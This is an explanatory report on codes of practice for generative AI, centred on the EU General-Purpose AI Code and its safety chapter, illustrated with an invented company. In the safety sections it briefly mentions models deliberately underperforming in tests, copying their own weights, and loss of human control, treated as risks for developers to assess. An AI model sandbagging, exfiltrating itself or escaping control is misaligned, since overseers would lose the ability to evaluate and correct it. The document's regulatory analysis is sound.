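# Codes of practice for generative AI companies whose own safety measures fall short

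## What a code of practice is and how it differs from a law

A code of practice is a document that sets out measures organisations can take to meet a legal duty or a public expectation. In workplace safety, where such codes are common, a statute requires employers to protect their staff and a code describes methods that will normally meet that requirement. Since 2023 governments have also used codes for generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, which produce text, images or other content on request. The European Union has a code for the companies that build the underlying models, Australia has several that cover chatbots and search engines, and Canada has one that is not backed by an AI statute.

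One attraction of a code of practice is that the law can set a broad duty and leave the detail to a document that is easier to replace. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm arising from these models. (A provider is the organisation that develops a model and places it on the market, and a general-purpose model can do many kinds of task.) The Act does not specify what counts as a good enough assessment. In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović and Soder (2025) describe the dilemma behind that choice: very specific rules go out of date before they take effect, and vague ones leave companies unsure what is required. Prović works at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, so the account is partly an insider's.

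### Codes, policies, guidance, standards and statutes

A company's own safety policy can look much like a code. OpenAI and Anthropic had both written policies on dangerous capabilities in their models before the European code appeared, and the code's safety chapter follows a similar pattern. But a company writes its own policy and can loosen it alone. The signatories of a code have all formally agreed to follow the same text, and no single signatory can amend it.

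Official guidance is harder to tell apart from a code, because both are usually optional and following either will normally satisfy the law. They differ in how courts treat them. If a prosecutor charges a British employer with breaking safety law and proves that it ignored the relevant part of a code formally approved by the Health and Safety Executive, the employer must show that it complied in some other way, or the court will find it at fault (HSE, 2024). Ordinary guidance has no such effect. In Australia, an approved workplace code is automatically admissible as evidence, and a court may use it to decide what precautions were reasonably practicable, according to Safe Work Australia's *Codes of Practice and Guidance Material*. The law firm Howes Percival advises British employers to treat an unapproved code as guidance.

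A technical standard specifies how to make or test something and is usually written by a specialist standards body. Howes Percival notes that standards generally have no legal effect unless a statute or regulation calls for them. EU law gives some standards more weight than a code, because a company that meets an officially published "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. European standards bodies can take years to produce one, so the AI Act lets providers of general-purpose models rely on a code in the meantime.

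A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it binds a company whether or not the company agrees. A code normally gets any legal force it has from a statute, so the two are often parts of one arrangement. Lawyers call it co-regulation when industry or experts write the detailed rules and a public authority approves or enforces them.

Safe Work Australia publishes four tests for deciding whether a subject suits a code, and a subject has to pass most of them. The legislation should need practical detail, the risk should be significant or widespread, there should be preferred ways of dealing with it, and knowledge of those methods should be settled enough that the code will not need frequent updating. Generative AI easily passes the test on practical detail but does badly on settled knowledge, so an AI code would probably need frequent updating.

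### Six instruments in order of legal force

A document's name is a poor guide to its legal force. Canada consulted the public on a "code of practice" for generative AI and then issued a "code of conduct". In Australian online safety law, an "industry standard" consists of binding rules written by the regulator and has little in common with a technical standard. It is safer to look at who wrote the text, whether a company can stay out, and what happens to a company that falls short.

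| Instrument | Who writes it | Can a company stay out? | What a failure can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Companies, often with a government | Yes | Criticism |
| Voluntary code with no law behind it | A government, after consultation | Yes | Criticism |
| Voluntary code that helps prove compliance with a law | Independent experts, in the EU's case | Yes, but it must prove compliance another way | Enforcement of the law behind the code |
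| Registered code (Australia) | Industry associations | No | A direction to comply, then civil penalties |
| Industry standard (Australia) | The regulator | No | Civil penalties |
| Statute | A legislature | No | The penalties that the statute sets |

The best-known pledge is the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), in which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised, among other things, internal and external security testing before release.

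Canada's code of September 2023 is more detailed but has no more legal force. It has eighteen measures, including outside audits before a system is released to the public, according to the OECD policy database entry *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) called the code a "critical bridge" to a planned AI statute. The bill for that statute died when Parliament was prorogued ahead of the 2025 election, as MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* explains.

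The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the AI Act. A company that declines the code must still comply with the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

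According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, an industry code becomes enforceable once it is registered. Industry associations draft the code, and the eSafety Commissioner may register it if satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards". eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* describes codes that cover generative AI services and companion chatbots. A company that disobeys a direction to comply with them risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

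If a draft code falls short, the Commissioner can write an industry standard instead. One standard, in force since December 2024, covers "nudify" apps, which use generative AI to create fake nude images, and online marketplaces that offer generative models. eSafety's *New world-first standards set new rules* reports that the Commissioner wrote it after refusing industry's own drafts.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, is an example of a statute. It requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk (California *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

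This order reflects legal force, not strictness. An optional code can require more of the companies that accept it than a binding law that lets each company set its own terms. California's statute is binding but leaves much of the substance to the company, which defines its own risk thresholds. Prović and Soder find the optional European code more prescriptive than earlier voluntary frameworks, with templates, timelines and instructions on what to test and when.

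### Internal safety measures and three ways they fall short

All six instruments are meant to influence what happens inside a company. Internal safety measures are the policies, tests, safeguards, staffing and reporting a company uses to manage the risks of its own models. One is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output before the public can use the model. Another is security around the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

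Other measures assign responsibility and resources. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers the part of the European code that requires a provider to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. The provider must also give those people enough staff, funding, information and computing power. Many companies combine these measures in a safety framework, a written policy on which risks the company tests for, what it will not accept, and what it does when it reaches a limit.

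Calling a company's measures "inadequate" can mean several things. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, distinguishes deficiencies in a control's design from deficiencies in its operation. The design is deficient if a necessary control is missing, or if an existing control would not reliably do its job even when everyone followed it. The operation is deficient if a well-designed control does not work as designed, or if the person responsible lacks the authority to carry it out. The PCAOB drew these distinctions for financial reporting, but they apply fairly well to AI.

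If a company that runs a companion chatbot has never checked how it responds to a child who mentions self-harm, a safety measure is missing. If the company checks with only twenty short English prompts, when real conversations run for hours and in many languages, the measure is too weak. If it has a thorough test on paper but launches a new version before anyone has run the test, it is not following its own measure. A child using the chatbot may come to the same harm in all three cases, but a regulator would have to respond to each differently.

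If a safety measure is **missing**, a code can require the company to adopt it. This is the easiest fault for a code to fix because a code is largely a list of things to do, and an outsider can often spot a gap by comparing the company's published policy with the list. Codes can also have gaps, as in 2023, when eSafety held back an Australian code for search engines after Microsoft and Google announced that they would build generative AI into search. According to eSafety's *Search engine code gets green light with new AI protections*, the regulator agreed to register the code after telling industry to add protections against the new risks.

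Fixing a weak safety measure requires a judgement about how much is enough. Another rule requiring "testing" achieves nothing, because the company already tests. Someone has to set a minimum, or examine the company's test and find it inadequate, and then have the power to require a better one. That takes technical expertise, and on many AI risks the experts have not agreed on a minimum.

**A measure that the company does not follow** calls for evidence of the company's conduct, from records, inspections and staff reports, and some penalty for breaking the commitment. A better-written policy will not help. The PCAOB's point about authority also applies here, because a general instruction to take safety seriously will not help if the head of testing has no power to delay a launch.

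A regulator that mistakes one fault for another can easily make things worse, for instance by demanding a longer framework from a company that isn't following the one it has. California's statute addresses the three faults unevenly. It requires companies without a framework to write one, and companies that ignore their framework to comply with it. Weak frameworks are harder for the statute to address because the developer chooses the thresholds and the mitigations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the statute as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies get the means to check the companies' claims. It is unclear whether that checking will expose frameworks that are complete and obeyed but still too weak, and the paper calls for California to strengthen its capacity for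 evaluation.

### How codes came to generative AI

The EU had already tried codes on social media platforms. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes a 2016 code on illegal hate speech and a 2018 code on disinformation, which drew criticism for lacking enforcement mechanisms and was strengthened in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments wanted something in place faster than they could legislate. The White House announced its pledges in July 2023. Canada consulted on its code that summer and published it in September, prompted by concern about systems like ChatGPT, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. Codes entered the AI Act late in its negotiation, after France, Germany and Italy had argued in November 2023 for self-regulation through codes instead of untested rules for the underlying models. Thirteen independent experts then drafted the European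 code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Some American states passed laws without adopting codes first. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that by October 2026, New York and Illinois had joined California in legislating on safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Governments dealing with much the same companies have chosen quite different instruments, and it is not obvious which of them chose well. That depends on how codes guide companies in practice, and on how outsiders can assess whether a company's safety measures are adequate and whether the company follows them. Regulators must also decide when a code is preferable to a statute and when it needs the support of one.

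## Who writes a code and how

How much a code demands of companies depends partly on who drafts it. Companies or their associations can write the text and submit it to a regulator for approval, as under Australia's online safety law. Under EU data protection law, associations of companies that handle personal data likewise write codes of conduct, and a data protection authority decides whether to approve them. A government can also write the text itself and ask for comments, as Canada did in 2023. For its general-purpose AI code, the EU had independent experts write the text under the AI Office's supervision.

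The argument for letting companies draft a code is that they know their own systems and can tell which rules are workable. The objection is that they will write rules they already meet. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published *Bias baked in* (2025), which describes the European bodies that write AI standards as "heavily skewed towards the tech industry". Industry experts do much of the drafting in these bodies. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank less hostile to industry, also notes that civil society and trade unions make up a smaller proportion of the people who write such standards.

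The AI Act also requires providers to publish a summary of their training data. A government body, the AI Office, wrote the template for that summary in-house while the code was being written. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the office showed its preliminary ideas to the people working on the code and took their feedback until 31 January 2025. Every provider must fill in the template, including those that declined to sign the code.

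### How the EU came to use independent experts

The idea of including codes of practice in the Act seems to come from a November 2023 paper by France, Germany and Italy. Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reports that the paper backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments had proposed codes of practice in their own versions of the rules for these models. Negotiators later added them to the Act in closed talks that left no public record.

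Article 56 of the EU AI Act contains little about procedure. The AI Office may invite providers to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". The code was due by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act took effect. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August, the Commission could impose common rules of its own, which gave companies a good reason to take part.

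At first the AI Office leaned towards drafting the code in private, according to CSIS. In July 2024 a group of MEPs wrote to demand that it involve civil society and academics as well as companies, as ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) reports. Commissioner Thierry Breton replied that there would be an open call for participants, according to Bertuzzi's *EU's AI Office to make open call for help* (2024). The plan was still unsettled at the end of that month, when the press release opening the public consultation, the European Commission's *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024), referred to "the Commission's upcoming draft". By the end of September the office had instead appointed as chairs and vice-chairs thirteen unpaid outside experts, who wrote the code.

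### Four rounds of drafting

The consultation drew 427 submissions. Industry groups had complained that the 10 September deadline was too soon and asked for at least two more weeks, according to Euronews' *Tech industry wants more time to reply to AI consultation* (2024). They received an eight-day extension. Nearly 1,000 people joined the first plenary meeting, held online on 30 September. More than two-thirds were academics or individual experts, 21 percent came from industry, and only 4 percent represented companies that build the models.

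The AI Office divided the work among four groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should organise itself to manage it. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake. After each draft, participants had two to four weeks to comment in writing. The working groups met online. The chairs also held separate workshops with providers and briefed the member states and Parliament before rewriting the text.

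| Version | Published | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages, 22 measures and a list of open questions |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages of commitments, measures and performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents, 18 commitments, no performance indicators |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters, 12 commitments |

The final text came out more than two months late. The drop in the number of commitments is poor evidence that the code became weaker, since drafters can merge commitments as well as delete them. Some changes in wording matter more than the number.

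In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs planned to attach performance indicators that would show whether a company had carried out each measure, with several for the most severe risks. They also suggested "if-then" rules, under which finding a given capability in a model would trigger specified safeguards. According to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, the second draft contained specific indicators. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs dropped the indicators and tightened the reporting commitments instead.

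Indicators are a natural place to set a minimum, so without them the AI Office has to judge whether a company has done enough. But fixed indicators written in early 2025 could easily have been out of date before the office gained its enforcement powers.

The chairs also narrowed the list of risks that every provider of the most capable models had to assess. The second draft separated mandatory "systemic risks" from additional risks to consider, and in the third draft the chairs moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the mandatory list to the additional one. A group of MEPs objected that the drafters were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" what legislators had agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

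On copyright, earlier drafts called for companies to carry out "due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. The third draft called only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Campaigners saw this as a retreat, but the legal scholar Martin Ebers argues in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) that even the softer version went too far. He says the AI Act contains neither this duty nor the third draft's requirement for outside risk assessments before a model's release, so the code would add to the law it is supposed to explain. Critics could therefore fault the same draft for weakening the Act and for going beyond it, and both criticisms had some basis, since they mostly concerned different provisions.

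The chairs also improved the code by adding a standard form on which a company can record the information it must document about a model, and by separating transparency, copyright and safety, which apply to different sets of companies. But the separation let the three parts diverge in style and structure, as the AI Office had dropped its plan for one chair to coordinate the whole text. By the end, the parts were distinct enough for a company to sign only one of them, as xAI did.

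### The dispute over privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, makes the fullest case that companies had too much influence. Model providers met the chairs in dedicated workshops, and fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. In their own online meetings, they could not unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the organisers normally took the top ten. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* adds that participants could ask to speak, but only ten preselected people spoke at each meeting. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, organisers told them only minor changes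 were still possible.

Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. That was true by headcount, but attending a plenary on mute gives a participant much less influence than talking with the people writing the text. CSIS had predicted in November 2024 that the most relevant exchanges would probably take place in the provider workshops.

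The European Commission denied any favouritism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, in which providers, "as the main addressees of the Code", had dedicated workshops in addition to the plenary.

Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, offers a better defence, though he is not a neutral observer. He co-chaired the working group on transparency and copyright and helped write the copyright rules. He accepts that providers had a special position but argues that the Act gives them one, because it invites them to "participate" and lets everyone else "support". They are also the only companies that the rules bind and that can sign, and they know the technology best. Other groups could ask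 the chairs for a meeting, and some did. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* includes OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, as well as Getty Images, the German news agency dpa, and associations of music and scientific publishers. The list may not be typical, because it covers only one of the thirteen experts, and the companies' opponents are unusually well organised on copyright.

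Peukert also points out that the chairs could overrule the companies. European standards bodies have to seek consensus, but the chairs had no such duty, and Peukert says they adopted rules that some or even most stakeholders rejected. The third draft supports this, since it included outside risk assessments even though industry had pushed back against external evaluation and Ebers could find no basis for it in the Act.

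Still, the chairs needed companies to sign what they wrote. In February 2025, months before there was a final text, Meta announced that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that some in the EU had come to measure the code's success by whether large American companies signed it, which let those companies threaten to refuse. Nemitz was a director at the Commission until 2025, and Oueslati works at a think tank on AI governance. They also allege that leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest version of the text. MediaLaws confirms that providers were consulted between the third draft and the final one, but does not confirm what the companies saw.

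The most specific evidence of influence comes from confidential papers, obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, in which Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. The next draft included that change. This does not prove that the papers caused it, and the chairs may have had their own legal reasons. Outsiders will struggle to find out, because the chairs signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's permission.

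A separate complaint concerned the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that two of the firms, Wavestone and Intellera, had commercial ties to AI companies, and that Wavestone received a Microsoft partner award during the drafting. The consultants reportedly organised meetings and summarised written comments. This is a smaller role than drafting, but a summary can affect which comments the drafters notice.

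Some participants outside the large companies were satisfied. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reports that the final text reflected most of the non-profit's recommendations, although large technology companies founded the organisation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation shaped the code "to a significant extent". Providers had better access than anyone else, and the text on discrimination and copyright changed in their favour. It is less clear that they got the code they wanted, since they later criticised much of it.

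### Who was responsible for the result

Peukert's main finding is that no single actor controlled all three steps that turned a draft into a working code. The chairs wrote it, the providers decided whether to sign, and the AI Office and a board of member states' representatives then assessed whether it was adequate. Nobody held a formal vote. All three steps were complete within about three weeks of publication, and Peukert infers that the text of 10 July already stayed within the "red lines" of everyone whose agreement it needed.

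Peukert sees some legitimacy in such broad support, but thinks it leaves accountability unclear. For example, in a 2026 dispute, an MEP complained that the code seemed to excuse some providers from keeping information on energy use that the AI Act requires. The Commission answered that it could only judge the code as a whole and could not amend it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The chairs had finished their work by then, and the signatories had no reason to ask for a stricter text. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain its position.

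### What each method does well and badly

Government drafting is probably the quickest. Canada consulted and published within a few months, whereas the European code took more than eleven months from the call for participants and overran its schedule. Industry drafting can be quick if the regulator accepts the draft, but a rejection means another round. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports complaints that the pace of the European process, and the technical knowledge needed to follow the drafts, kept people out. Those barriers are hardest on small organisations, some of which had one or two people following the whole process.

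Companies know their own models best, so a government that drafts a code alone has to hire people with that knowledge or get it from the companies. Independent experts can supply it instead. Leading AI researchers helped draft the EU's code without pay, but the only chairs who were lawyers were those in charge of copyright, which may have contributed to the arguments about whether the text matched the AI Act.

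Government drafting has the most legitimacy, because voters and courts know whom to hold responsible. The legitimacy of an industry draft depends on a regulator that is willing and able to refuse it. Expert drafting falls between the two. The experts have no financial stake, but nobody elected them, and Ebers objects that no procedural rules governed their work. The chairs met members of the European Parliament during the drafting, so Ebers is wrong to claim that Parliament had no input.

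None of the methods keeps industry influence out. When companies write the first draft, they choose the starting point, and a regulator has to argue for every addition. When officials write it, companies can lobby them in private meetings. The European method took the drafting away from companies, but they could still refuse to sign, as they can with any voluntary code. The Commission's best response was its power to impose rules if the code failed. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underusing that power and urged it to be ready to adopt a stricter code without the companies' signatures.

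## What a code asks a company to do

The safety and security chapter is the most extensive of the three in the EU's general-purpose AI code and applies to the fewest companies. All providers of general-purpose models have duties on transparency and copyright, but the European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". The AI Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text and a statement from the chairs, who had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

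The Act requires these companies to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands these four duties into ten commitments. A company first writes down how it manages risk. It then applies that procedure to each model before release, sends the results to the AI Office, and repeats the process when something important changes.

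The words "appropriate" and "state of the art" appear throughout the code, and a glossary partly defines them. "Best practice" means whatever methods the providers of these models accept as the best. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. The companies therefore cannot lower that standard by agreeing to do little, although they do much of the research themselves. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, which leaves more room for interpretation.

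Norwick is an invented company used here to illustrate the steps. Its model, Norwick 4, turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks. The model, its test results and the dates below are also invented.

### The safety framework

A company uses what it knows about its current and planned models to write a safety framework, which the chapter calls a Safety and Security Framework. The company must set out its tests, limits and safeguards, and justify the level of risk it will accept. The framework also sets "trigger points" for quick tests between full assessments. A company can tie these to dates, stages of development, the amount of computation used in training or a change in who can use the model. The company must also forecast when it will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than its current ones, and state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions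 to proceed.

The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in this group, and at least two weeks before release. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. A November 2025 framework hosted by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, closely follows the chapter. It contains commitments to define risk levels based on capabilities, set safeguards for each level and estimate when higher levels may arrive.

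Norwick's framework has two levels for cyberattack capability. At Level 1, a model can help an amateur carry out well-known attacks. At Level 2, a model can break into a well-defended simulated company network in at least half of its attempts, without human help. Norwick chose the figure of half, which the chapter does not require. It treats Level 2 as its limit and promises not to release a Level 2 model without special safeguards.

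Each company must carry out its own review of its framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or staff are not following it. The review covers both adequacy and compliance, which roughly match the auditors' distinction between a control's design and its operation. The company must also record each time it departed from the framework, and why.

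### Identifying and analysing the risks

Companies have no choice about four risks, which they must assess for every model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Beyond these four, the company draws up its own list. It must consider risks such as major accidents, harm to public mental health, discrimination and concentration of power, and then decide which are systemic for its model. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Applying these criteria takes judgement, so a company that wants a short list has some room to argue for one.

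The company then writes scenarios for each risk it has identified. Norwick cannot leave out cyberattacks, so its staff describe a criminal gang that uses the model to find unknown flaws in hospital software, and an amateur who attacks a water company. The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate".

In the analysis, the company gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. Test results must be accurate, reproducible and a reasonable guide to what the model would do outside the laboratory. Testers have to bring out the model's full ability, since a model with poor tools or too little computing time can look harmless. They must at least match the skill of the attackers in the scenarios and the tools that real users will have. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately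 underperforms. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is for a company that looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. That company must then treat the lack of an outside test as an extra source of uncertainty. The second exception could become a loophole if companies write their calls so narrowly that few evaluators can answer.

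Norwick's own testers find that the model breaks into the simulated network in four attempts out of ten. An outside team gives it better tools and more computing time, and it succeeds in six.

The rules on estimating risk are much looser than the rules on testing. A company can express its estimate as a range of probabilities multiplied by a range of damages in euros, or as a word such as "moderate", as long as it used methods that are at least state of the art.

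### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The company now compares its findings with the limits in its framework and decides whether to go ahead. For each of the four compulsory risks, the framework must contain measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also allow a safety margin in case its tests are flawed, the model later improves or people get around the safeguards.

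Norwick 4 has reached the limit with six successes out of ten. Four might have been enough, once Norwick had allowed for the chance that its testers had missed something. Under the chapter, Norwick may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Level 2 was also the highest level in its framework, so Norwick has to write a Level 3. A company can therefore go past the limit, but it needs stronger safeguards once it reaches it.

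The chapter lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. A company can also revise its framework, so it could loosen a limit before a launch, provided that the new version is at least state of the art, records how and why it changed, and reaches the regulator, the AI Office, within five business days of approval. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore slightly overstates the constraint when it argues that companies that fix limits in advance cannot adjust their tolerance when a release is near.

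### Safeguards and security

Safeguards have to suit the way the company releases its model, and they must withstand attempts to defeat them. The chapter gives eight examples, including filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. All eight are optional, so the company chooses its own combination and then tests whether it works.

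Norwick trains the model to refuse to attack networks, adds a filter and gives the full version only to vetted security firms. Hired testers still get a harmful answer in one attempt out of fifty. Norwick decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. Another company might think one in fifty is far too many, and the chapter doesn't set a maximum acceptable rate.

The part on protecting a model from theft is much more specific. Each company sets a security goal that covers insiders and outside attackers. The glossary defines outside attackers as comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who start without access to the company. This definition leaves out foreign intelligence services, so a company has to plan for them only if it expects them to attack. Insider threats include a model that copies its own weights.

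An appendix lists measures such as multi-factor authentication, a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption with at least 256-bit security, background checks, and a review at least every six months of who has access. A company can use an alternative if it achieves the same objective. Models less capable than one anybody can already download are exempt.

The two parts probably differ because experts know more about security than about safeguards. Organisations have protected valuable data for decades, and many of the security measures are routine. Nobody has comparable experience of making a language model refuse every dangerous request. Settled knowledge was one of Safe Work Australia's criteria for a good subject for a code, and security meets this criterion more easily than safeguards do.

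### The model report

Before release, the company writes a Safety and Security Model Report. The central part is a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, along with the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. The company also has to explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It includes its test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, any available reports by outsiders, and a general outline of its development plans for the next six months.

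The samples help officials judge how good the test was, which is hard to do from a success rate alone. An official who reads five of Norwick 4's attempts can see whether the model failed because the network was well defended or because the test software crashed. The AI Office can also ask for more samples.

A company must give the Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. It can send the full version up to 15 business days later if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and has an interim report. The company does not need the Office's approval to release the model. It normally updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and it must update any report when it has reason to think that the report's argument no longer holds.

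The public sees much less. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they can remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on outside scrutiny. The company initially decides whether publication is necessary.

### How a general phrase becomes a checklist

Commitment 8 requires companies to "clearly define responsibilities" for managing systemic risk at all levels. That phrase alone would allow almost any organisation chart, but the chapter narrows it by describing an arrangement that will normally be enough for each of the four responsibilities.

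| Responsibility | Arrangement that will normally be enough |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as research or products |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside checks where appropriate |

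Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements. The third row probably contains the most important detail, because an executive whose success depends on launching a product is badly placed to judge whether the launch is safe.

The European Commission's report on Commitment 8, published on 28 October 2026, takes this process further. It concentrates on this measure because "the need for clarification is greatest here". The report interprets the text according to its ordinary meaning, the surrounding law and its purpose, and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It also sets priorities for companies and offers a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities. The phrase gained this detail within sixteen months of the code's publication, and nobody had to redraft the code or ask the signatories to agree again.

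The code requires outside evaluators to be "adequately qualified". The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what that should involve.

A checklist can establish that Norwick has a chief risk officer who does not run a product team, but it is less useful for finding out whether anyone listens to that officer. The chapter does not give the risk officer a veto over a launch that the head of products wants. Companies do have to give the people responsible for managing risk enough resources, and they have to promote a "healthy risk culture". Possible signs of one include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and the absence of retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities. These signs are harder to check than an organisation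 chart, but they bear more directly on whether a safety team has authority.

### Serious incidents and records

The code uses the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Under Article 3(49), it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
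- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The compliance vendor Standard Intelligence points out that an indirect link is enough. The European Commission (2025) noted in its September draft guidance that the Act does not define an "incident" or require companies to report one that is not serious.

How quickly a company must send its first report depends on the harm.

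| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights by an intruder or by the model itself | 5 days |
| The death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's mental or physical health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

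The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and they apply "save in exceptional circumstances". A company also has to report if it has no proof but suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm. The report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

The second row does not match any of the four outcomes in the Act. The code sets a deadline for reporting a theft of weights that has not yet harmed anyone, but it is unclear whether such a theft fits the Act's definition. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable but that future ones may not be.

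Suppose criminals get around Norwick's filter and use the model to break into a delivery company. Norwick learns of its model's involvement on 3 March, so its first report is due by 8 March. If the attack had irreversibly disrupted a power network, the deadline would have been 5 March. The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, what Norwick has done or plans to do, and what it recommends the authorities do. The root cause analysis can come later.

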